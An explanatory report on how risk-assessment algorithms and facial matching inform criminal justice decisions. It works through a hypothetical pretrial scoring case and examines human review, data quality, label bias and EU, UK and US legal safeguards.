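# Human Review and Data Quality as Safeguards for Algorithm-Informed Criminal Justice Decisions

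## How algorithms inform criminal justice decisions, and the safeguards around them

Police forces, courts, probation services and parole boards in many countries use algorithms to help decide what to do about a particular person. Most of these algorithms are risk assessment instruments, which are formulas or models that use facts about a person to estimate the chance of a future event, such as rearrest or a missed court date. Others compare a picture of an unknown face with a database of known faces. Usually an official receives the output and makes the decision, and the law protects the person affected mainly by requiring human review of the output and good data behind it. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on where errors arise and who can notice them.

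Such instruments are routine before trial in the United States. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, in its *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used one. The same organisation publishes the full formula for one of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), so readers can work through a case by hand.

### From a court record to a judge's decision

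New Orleans police have arrested Paul, an invented 22-year-old defendant, for theft. An older charge against him is still pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, and court records show that he missed two hearings in the past two years. The PSA turns nine such factors into three outputs: a score for failure to appear in court, a score for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Under the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), Paul's record is scored as follows.

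| Paul's record | Points, failure to appear | Points, new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 at arrest | not used | 2 |
| A charge still pending | 1 | 3 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Two missed hearings in the past two years | 4 | 2 |
| Total points | 6 | 8 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 5 | 5 |

He has two points towards the violence flag, which needs four, so no flag appears.

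A local matrix then converts the scores into a risk category, using thresholds that people have chosen. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, two scores of five put a defendant in Risk Level V, the highest. The recommendation at that level is a detention hearing, with maximum supervision if the judge releases the defendant. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes the PSA as an additional tool for judges, who make the decision using their knowledge of the law, the circumstances of the case and their discretion. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

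Suppose Paul was in jail in another state on the day of his second missed hearing. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2022) instructs assessors not to count a hearing that a person missed while in custody. But assessors work from databases, and if the jail record is not in them, the missed hearing still counts. The manual also bars assessors from using self-reported information, so Paul's explanation does not affect his score until someone finds the jail record. Removing that one hearing lowers his failure-to-appear points from six to four and his failure-to-appear score to 4. His arrest score stays at 5. The matrix now places him at Level IV, where the recommendation is release with intensive supervision.

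Staff can make other mistakes at this stage. If they had booked Paul for robbery, a violent offence, that would have triggered the violence flag and raised his risk by one level.

Errors in the formula itself differ because they affect everyone who is scored. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand to avoid human error. Software prevents addition mistakes, but a fault in the software recurs in every case. The choice of what to predict also matters. Developers train a model on a recorded outcome, called its label, which is only a proxy for what they want to predict. In Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, the outcome "new criminal arrest" covers arrests by citation or summons as well as those that end in custody. Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending. If police arrest one group more readily than another for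 the same conduct, the label reflects that group's real behaviour less accurately, which is called label bias. Another problem, called selective labels, is that outcomes exist only for people whom courts released, so nobody can observe whether a detained person would have returned to court.

The thresholds also add some arbitrariness. If Paul had turned 23 the day before his arrest, his score would have been two points lower, and the matrix would have put him at Level IV even with both missed hearings on his record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, that where to set a threshold is a normative choice, which data cannot settle. A lower threshold for "high risk" flags more people who would not have had the outcome (false positives), while a higher one misses more people who would have. The recommendation for each risk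 level is also a local policy choice, because each jurisdiction writes its own matrix.

The judge comes last and can err in two ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different decision. The other is overriding a sound recommendation for a bad reason.

### Other decisions, other arrangements

The human being at the end of the chain does not always have the power that Paul's judge has.

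At sentencing, judges may see scores from instruments such as COMPAS, a commercial product, when they choose between prison and a community sentence or set the length of a sentence. In the Netherlands, they receive the score indirectly, through probation officers who advise prosecutors and judges on conditions such as treatment or a ban from a certain area. The officers must use a risk instrument when preparing this advice, and for general reoffending that instrument is OxRec. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, describes how officers weigh the score in their advice, so judges consider it after another professional has already assessed it.

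Prisoners in Louisiana must have a low-risk score on an instrument named TIGER before they can ask for parole. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that no other state uses such scores to bar people from the parole process automatically. The score includes old parole violations but not a prisoner's efforts at rehabilitation. ProPublica described a man whose drinking and missed curfews while on parole for a 1994 drug conviction counted heavily against him three decades later. No parole board member weighs the score against anything else for the people it excludes. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) mentions a new review of these prisoners' files before their mandatory release, but the review concerns only the conditions of supervision and does not change eligibility.

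Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the chance that a woman who has reported violence will suffer another attack by the same man. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, officers ask 35 questions and the system returns one of five risk levels. "Medium" means a police follow-up within 30 days, "high" within a week, and "extreme" means round-the-clock protection. The dangerous error here is a score that is too low, the opposite of the error in Paul's case. Police are supposed to catch it, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that officers have the power to raise the score. A 2014 study cited by the BBC found that they accepted the score 95% of the time. That figure alone cannot show automation bias, since officers should accept a score that is right, but it does mean they rarely changed it.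 The data can also mislead. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that if police protection prevents further violence, a database that omits the protection will record the case as low risk.

Face matching predicts nothing about the future. Police take an image, often from video footage, and software proposes people who resemble the face in it. A false positive in this setting is simply the wrong person. (Police departments have also begun to draft incident reports with AI, as Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, describes, but those tools produce a text and not a score or a match.)

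### What the formulas are and how well they predict

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk instruments in use are old-fashioned statistics, in effect weighted sums like Paul's. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each factor goes with a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, whose owner publishes little about it, also suggest that it is close to a linear formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real application of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex models may add little because the inputs are few: age, criminal history, pending charges, perhaps employment. Dutch lawyers now dispute whether such instruments count as AI under the EU's AI Act. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues take up this question in *Wat valt onder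 de AI-verordening?*, using OxRec as their example.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these tools. If 5% of people reoffend, a formula that predicts "no" for everyone is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who reoffend. Researchers therefore mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen one who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

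*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary. For sentencing tools, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the tool ranks the first as higher risk seven times in ten. This is well above chance but far from knowing what any one person will do. These figures may also overstate the tools' accuracy, as Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 large independent studies to be at high risk of bias.

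The AUC measures only how well an instrument ranks people by risk. If a formula doubled everyone's estimated risk, their order would stay the same, so the AUC would not reveal the error. Detecting it requires checking calibration, which is whether estimated risks match actual rates. For example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk should go on to have the outcome. Fazel and colleagues found that only two of 36 studies had measured calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences. In the larger study, of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there actually were.

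Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that public debate tends to conflate: how well an instrument predicts, whether it predicts better than a human, and how its output affects the decisions of the people who receive it. The answer to one does not settle the others. An instrument can predict better than judges in a research comparison and still not improve court decisions, because judges ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

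### The rights at stake and the four safeguards

The most obvious right at stake for Paul is liberty. The presumption of innocence is also at stake, because his pending charge adds three points to his arrest total although no court has convicted him of it, while a past felony conviction would have added one. A fair trial requires that he can know and answer the material before the judge. The right to private life limits what information the state may collect about him and use in a formula, and whose faces it may search. Non-discrimination is at issue even when a formula leaves out race. OxRec uses income and a neighbourhood score, and the Dutch inspectorate concluded that both could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. If any of these rights is violated, the right to an effective remedy requires that the complaint be heard by someone with the power to correct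 the violation.

In human review, a person checks the algorithm's output in an individual case before the decision is made. Its strength is that the reviewer can consider facts the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg on the day of a hearing or a threat that none of the 35 questions covers. The reviewer needs time, some understanding of the score and the authority to depart from it.

Data quality covers both the records about the person and the data developers used to build the instrument. Good data practice should catch the wrong entry in Paul's file. It should also catch an instrument that does not suit the people it scores. Agencies can check this through validation, which means testing the instrument's predictions against real outcomes in the population where they use it. Agencies do not always validate their instruments. Dutch probation officers, for example, use two instruments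 for sexual offending that have not been validated in a Dutch population.

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of, understand, challenge and change a decision and the output behind it. It is useful because it brings in knowledge that no official has. At his hearing, for example, only Paul knows that he was in jail on the day in question. A list of the nine factors on his report helps him only if he or his lawyer sees it in time and can get the jail record.

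The fourth safeguard, reversibility, is the extent to which a wrong decision and its consequences can be undone, including how soon and how much effort or money that takes. It doesn't detect errors, but it limits the damage from errors the other safeguards miss. A judge can shorten a curfew a week later, but no one can undo a month in jail or a death that police protection might have prevented.

### When safeguards are sufficient

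A set of safeguards is sufficient if it detects errors, including design errors that affect everyone, corrects them before they cause serious harm, and does both equally well for different groups.

OxRec is the reason for naming errors of design. The Dutch inspectorate found three faults in the software that had distorted the predictions ever since probation services adopted the tool in 2018. It estimated by simulation that about 21% of people would have landed in a different risk category without them, usually a higher one. Officers had reviewed the scores case by case throughout. A reviewer who sees one file at a time has no correct score to compare it with, and an error that is present in every file looks normal. (The inspectorate did not examine how far the scores had changed the advice or the sentences.)

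Timing is a separate condition because a correction can come too late to help. If Paul's lawyer finds the jail record after three weeks, the error can be corrected, but Paul has already spent those weeks in a cell. Safeguards can also fail to protect people equally. A defendant with a busy lawyer or poor English has less chance of getting a record changed, and a judge may be more willing to override the algorithm in favor of some people than others.

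Algorithm-informed decisions should be compared with unaided human decisions, which also go wrong. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes a jurisdiction in which some judges released about 50% of defendants and others almost 90%. In a simulation on the same cases, a two-item checklist of age and earlier missed hearings would have detained 30% fewer people with no corresponding rise in misconduct. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study in which the PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than judges did on their own. An instrument whose safeguards fail the test may therefore be better or worse than what it replaced, which has to be determined case by case. Even without a score, Paul's judge would have had the second missed hearing in the file.

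## What laws and policies require

Legislators who let courts and police use algorithms usually require a person to take part in the decision, but few cite evidence that this person will catch the algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines this assumption by comparing the requirements in 41 policy documents from around the world with research on what people can do.

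### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green searched recent AI and privacy legislation, academic articles and news reports. Green also searched manuals, policies and court cases about criminal justice risk assessments in the United States and a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, both of which are disputed. Of the 41 documents, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance and ten concern the risk assessments or the screening tool. Green then read each document to identify its central principle about the human role.

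Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. They are modeled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and countries such as Argentina, Kenya and South Africa have adopted similar default prohibitions. Brazil and Uganda allow such decisions but attach protections. Twelve of the laws explicitly let a person ask for human intervention after an automated decision.

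Fourteen documents, including all ten about the American tools, emphasise discretion, meaning that an official must be free to depart from the tool's output. Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, stresses that judges need not follow it.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, to stop agencies from simply rubber-stamping automated decisions. Green found that none of them defines the word precisely. Together they suggest that a reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on the score.

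These counts cover only the documents Green collected. Green included the two American tools because they were controversial, and they account for ten of the fourteen documents on discretion. The more important finding, which does not depend on the counts, is that none of the policies required an agency to test how well people work with an algorithm before adopting it.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

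Green first argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Limits on "solely" automated decisions rarely matter in criminal justice, where a person nearly always makes the final decision, and an agency can escape them by adding a token sign-off. A right to human intervention afterwards helps only people who know about it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them. Green also cites research in which people given discretion follow bad advice and reject good advice, and evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants.

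Requiring "meaningful" review does little better on this account. Judges already have the authority to override an algorithm's recommendations. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Agencies also ask their staff to judge when an algorithm's predictions are wrong, after adopting the algorithm because it predicts better than those staff do.

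European and British data protection authorities have warned that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated. Spanish officers accepted VioGén's score 95% of the time, which would look suspicious by that measure. But if officers' overrides are typically less accurate than the score, guidance that encourages more overrides can increase errors. Green argues that an agency that distrusts a tool enough to want frequent overrides should improve the tool or stop using it.

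The second claim is that oversight rules legitimise faulty tools. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than people, then cite human oversight when someone objects to the algorithm. Blame also shifts from senior officials to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers, although the officers' superiors had chosen the software. The police chief said the investigation had failed, not the software.

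Green therefore proposes replacing case-by-case review with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. Some uses, including police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the tool. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would not use an untrustworthy algorithm for a decision that needs much discretion. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over decisions that need little discretion, where heavy human involvement might make results worse. In the remaining cases, people would still decide, using the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would run experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring overrides after adoption.

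The public or an elected body would then have to approve the written case. Green models this step on a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that since 2018 has required city departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. In Paul's case, the detention decision needs a good deal of discretion, and the PSA ranks defendants only moderately well. New Orleans would therefore have to show that judges decide better with the score than without it, not just that they are free to ignore it.

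The first claim is open to some objections. Green cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many algorithmic errors. Green also treats the upper limit of human oversight as an open empirical question, and mentions designs that seem to help, such as having people record a preliminary decision before they see the score. More importantly, reviewers do more than second-guess predictions. A judge who learns that Paul was in jail on the day of his missed hearing can correct an input without being a better forecaster than the formula. An experiment in which participants see only the facts that the formula used cannot measure such corrections.

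Green wants proof that human review works before anyone relies on it, but supports the alternative, institutional oversight, mainly by argument rather than evidence. A city council may also understand a risk model no better than a judge does. Still, the Dutch experience with OxRec favours Green's position. Probation officers reviewed the tool's scores for years without finding the software faults that an inspectorate later found.

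### European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer human intervention and let the person express their view and contest the decision.

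The EU's Law Enforcement Directive covers authorities when they process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. The GDPR, which is the model for many other laws, does not cover this work. The EU passed both in 2016, and member states must write the directive into national law.

Article 4 of the directive requires personal data to be relevant, not excessive, accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Authorities must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate in view of their purpose. The phrase "in view of their purpose" would help a defendant like Paul. He did miss the hearing, so the entry is true, but it misleads when an assessor uses it to estimate whether he will come back to court. The article is less help against a bad formula, because an instrument can double everyone's estimated risk even when the files are accurate.

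Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention. The person's consent does not lift the prohibition. Only a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, mentions challenging the decision.

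Paul's judge and a Dutch probation officer would not normally trigger this prohibition, because each makes their own decision or recommendation. Louisiana's parole rule would trigger it if a European country copied it, because under that rule the TIGER score alone can bar a prisoner from applying for parole. A European legislature could authorise such a rule only if it also gave prisoners a way to reach a human being.

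One provision of Article 11 prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, whether or not a person took part in the decision. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely behaviour. A probation service could not defend a discriminatory score by pointing out that an officer had read it.

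### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. It places duties on providers, who develop high-risk systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. A police force or probation service is usually a deployer. The duties apply only to software that counts as AI, and Dutch lawyers dispute whether OxRec does.

**Crime prediction.** *Article 5*(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing an offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Here "solely" refers to the basis for the prediction, whereas in data protection law it means that no human took part in the decision. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) summarises an exception for software that supports a person's own assessment, provided that this assessment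 rests on objective, checkable facts directly linked to a crime.

The ban is aimed at predictions such as software naming a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts. The exception applies if detectives have already found his fingerprints at a burgled house and use software to support their assessment of his involvement. Tools that predict reoffending are harder to classify because they profile people, but much of the profile consists of convictions, which are verifiable facts. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, explains that under the European Commission's guidelines a system must meet every condition of the ban to be prohibited, which sets a high threshold. Crime prediction systems outside the ban are classed as high-risk.

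The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include remote biometric identification, which covers police searches for an unknown face, and systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling. They also include systems that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim, as VioGén does, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it does only preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a vendor of risk scores cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that a judge makes the final decision.

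Article 10 requires the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and address their assumptions about what the data measure. This last duty comes closest to addressing label bias, but its effect depends largely on whether a regulator accepts arrests as a measure of offending.

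Checking for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which the law otherwise restricts. Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened a permission to process such data for this purpose. The permission now covers deployers of high-risk systems as well as providers, under strict conditions, so a probation service could check its own instrument. The new article expressly creates no duty for deployers to do so.

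Article 14 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Lawmakers evidently took account of part of the criticism, since the article names this bias. But they chose awareness as the remedy, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to verify the output.

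*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft put little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. The final Act partly addresses this in its rules for deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control the data. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures. However, the Act does not expressly require anyone to test reviewers by planting wrong scores among correct ones and counting how many they catch. The word "effectively" in Article 14 might give a regulator grounds to ask for such evidence.

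The Act's strictest human review requirement applies to remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept one in 25. The second reviewer adds much less if the same thing misleads both, which is likely because the software picks out strangers who resemble the person in the image.

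The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty. Police must still follow a weaker rule in Article 26: when they search recorded images for a face, they may not rely solely on the match to make a decision with adverse legal effects. The article does not specify how much other evidence they need.

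**Explanation.** The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, so it is more useful to defendants than Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 11 of the directive.

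The right has gaps, however. The matching recital, in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, is narrower because it describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, and a judge can usually say that a score was one factor among many. The article also assumes that the deployer makes the decision. In the Netherlands the probation service runs OxRec but a court passes sentence, so it is unclear who would have to explain the sentence to the defendant. National law may restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because it is overshadowed by the GDPR's own right to explanation.

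The table sets out how much turns on the presence of a person, or of facts that a person has checked.

| Rule | Output alone | Output plus a person or other facts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Unlawful, with exceptions for contract, consent and authorising law | Outside the article if the person's part is real |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Unlawful unless a law authorises it and offers human intervention | Outside the main prohibition; discriminatory profiling stays unlawful |
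| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Unlawful if a crime prediction rests only on profiling or personality | Lawful in support of a human assessment of verifiable facts |
| AI Act, Article 26, searches of recorded images | Police may take no adverse legal decision | Lawful, with no fixed amount of other evidence |

Under each of the four rules in the table, adding a person or further facts to the decision can make an unlawful use lawful. None of the rules requires evidence that the person improves the decision.

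### When the European duties apply

The data protection rules already apply, and the ban in Article 5(1)(d) has applied since 2 February 2025. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans.

Most duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's amending regulation of 8 July 2026 set new dates. For the uses in Annex III, including those in policing and justice, the classification rules, system requirements, and duties of providers and deployers will apply from 2 December 2027. These rules include Articles 10, 14 and 26. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

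The Act generally applies to a high-risk system already in service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because the starting date is now later, more systems qualify for this grace period. A police force that begins using a risk tool in November 2027 can wait until August 2030 to comply, and so can one that later acquires another copy of a model already on the market, as long as the design stays the same. The rule could also discourage repairs, because an agency that rebuilds a faulty tool in 2028 may have to meet all the duties two years earlier than if it had left the fault in place.

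The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is doubtful that anyone can use it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027. The grace period for older systems also applies to the whole Act except its bans, so a defendant scored by an instrument already in use may have to wait until 2030 to use this right.

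The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. A system that conforms to these standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will determine much of what phrases such as "sufficiently representative" mean in practice.

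The same amendments softened Article 4, which already applied. It previously required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The separate rule that overseers must be competent remains, but does not apply until December 2027.

The amendments also fail to satisfy critics who consider the AI Act too burdensome. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the demands on high-risk systems were excessive from the start and that the amendments are more cosmetic than real, giving the EU only more time. Because of this delay, people scored by these systems depend mainly on the Law Enforcement Directive until the end of 2027, and its central prohibition stops applying once an official takes a real part in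 the decision.

### Britain, the Council of Europe and Washington State

The United Kingdom has relaxed its limits on automated decisions and tightened its definition of human involvement. British police could previously make a significant decision solely by automated means only if a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows them to make such decisions, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data. Police must inform the person, hear any representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the decision. They can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but only if someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

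The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature no longer exempts a decision from the rules. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can decide by regulation which kinds of involvement count, so the hardest part of the definition can change without a new Act.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and its terms are broad. Those states must ensure that people affected by an AI system with significant effects on human rights can get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by it. This wording includes decisions signed by a human, so it would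 plausibly cover Paul's hearing, where the judge receives the score and is free to reject it. The convention leaves it largely to national law to determine how a state meets the obligation.

Washington State's 2020 law on government use of facial recognition comes closest to combining the approaches that Green contrasts. It requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, meaning review by trained people with authority to change the decision. Police may not treat a match as the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest, but they may combine it with other evidence. The agency must tell a criminal defendant about a facial recognition search in good time before trial.

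The law also requires an agency, before anyone runs a search, to publish an accountability report that covers the system's error rates and possible effects on different groups, invite public comment and hold community meetings. The agency must test the software under operational conditions before using it for significant decisions. These tests concern the software, so an agency can satisfy the law without finding out how often its trained reviewers reject a wrong match.

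## What statistics show about the limits of clean data

European law requires data to be accurate, complete and representative. A risk assessment instrument built on such data can still mislead the officials who use it, because the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what they want to know.

The simplest requirement for clean data is that it be entered correctly. ProPublica reporters matched the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with court records by name and date of birth. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that some records had a wrong name or birth date, which attached a score to the wrong criminal history. The reporters found this error in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases (3.75%).

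Accurate data can still be incomplete. Every entry in Paul's file was correct, but the file lacked the out-of-state jail record that explained his missed hearing.

Data are representative if the people in them resemble the people the tool will score. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which tests COMPAS on Hispanic defendants, warns that tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for other groups. The same concern applies when an agency imports a tool from another country. Dutch probation services, for example, adopted OxRec, which researchers built on Swedish prison data.

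The last requirement is a valid label, meaning a recorded outcome that reflects the real one. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* separates accuracy from validity. Developers measure accuracy by holding back part of their data and checking the tool's predictions against it. This test treats the recorded outcome as correct, so it cannot reveal when that outcome differs from the real one.

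### How correct arrest records can mislead

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group reoffend once within two years. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and a quarter of those in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily. Clerks enter every arrest correctly, no arrest is missing, and the data cover everyone. The recorded rearrest rate is 10% in the first group and 5% in the second, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

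A tool trained on these records will rate the first group as twice as risky, as long as its inputs include something that differs between the groups, such as neighbourhood. Validation will not expose the problem, because about 10% of the people with a 10% score do get rearrested, so the tool looks well calibrated. A larger dataset does not help, since a million people in each group would still yield 10% and 5%. A judge who reviews the score has only the same arrest records to check it against.

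It is hard to establish how closely real arrest data resemble this example, because nobody has a full record of offending. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without being caught. These missed offenses would make one group look worse than another only if police caught offenders at different rates in different groups.

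There is good reason to think that arrest records overstate Black people's share of drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite American survey data in which Black people made up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. The comparison is rough because drug arrests also cover dealing, and frequent users have more chances to be caught than occasional ones. They also cite a meta-analysis that found police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones.

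Extra information can make label bias worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote an argument by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel about two people with the same number of past arrests, one living in a heavily policed area and one in a lightly policed area. The person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences, and so is probably less likely to offend again. But a tool that includes the neighbourhood will score this person as the higher risk, because living in a heavily policed area predicts arrest. If the aim is to predict behaviour, the developer does better to leave the neighbourhood out, even though the information is accurate.

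### Selective labels

Courts create another gap in the data when they detain people. Suppose 100 defendants have the same values on every factor a formula uses. A judge detains 40 and releases 60, and police later rearrest six of those released, so the recorded rearrest rate for this kind of defendant is 10%. If the judge had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 40 had been rearrested, to 46%, if all of them had. Even perfectly accurate court records could not narrow this range.

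Whether the 10% figure fits the whole group depends on why the judge detained those 40. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between useful facts available to a judge but not to a formula, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, and distractions such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. If the judge relied on useful facts, the people released were safer than the people detained, and 10% is too low for the whole group. But 10% may be about right if the judge was merely tired. A developer who sees only the file cannot tell which reason applied.

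Selective labels also hide mistaken detentions. The court finds out when a man released by a judge commits a robbery, but nobody learns whether a man the judge detained would have stayed out of trouble. Judges, and any agency that tries to monitor them, therefore get lopsided feedback on their overrides. Researchers can recover part of the missing information by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, as a well-known study of bail decisions did, but only by making further assumptions about how the judges choose.

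### Feedback in predictive policing

Police forces also use software to decide where to send patrols. The software's output affects the data it will use next, because officers find crime only in places they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this process with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for past incidents in A and black balls for past incidents in B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovers a crime that day, a new ball of the same colour goes in as well. The officer is then slightly more likely to return to the same area the next morning.

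Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The urn settles at a random mixture of red and black, rather than the even split one would hope for, and the mixture depends on the starting balls and the first few draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so sending 90% of patrols to one area is as likely as dividing them evenly.

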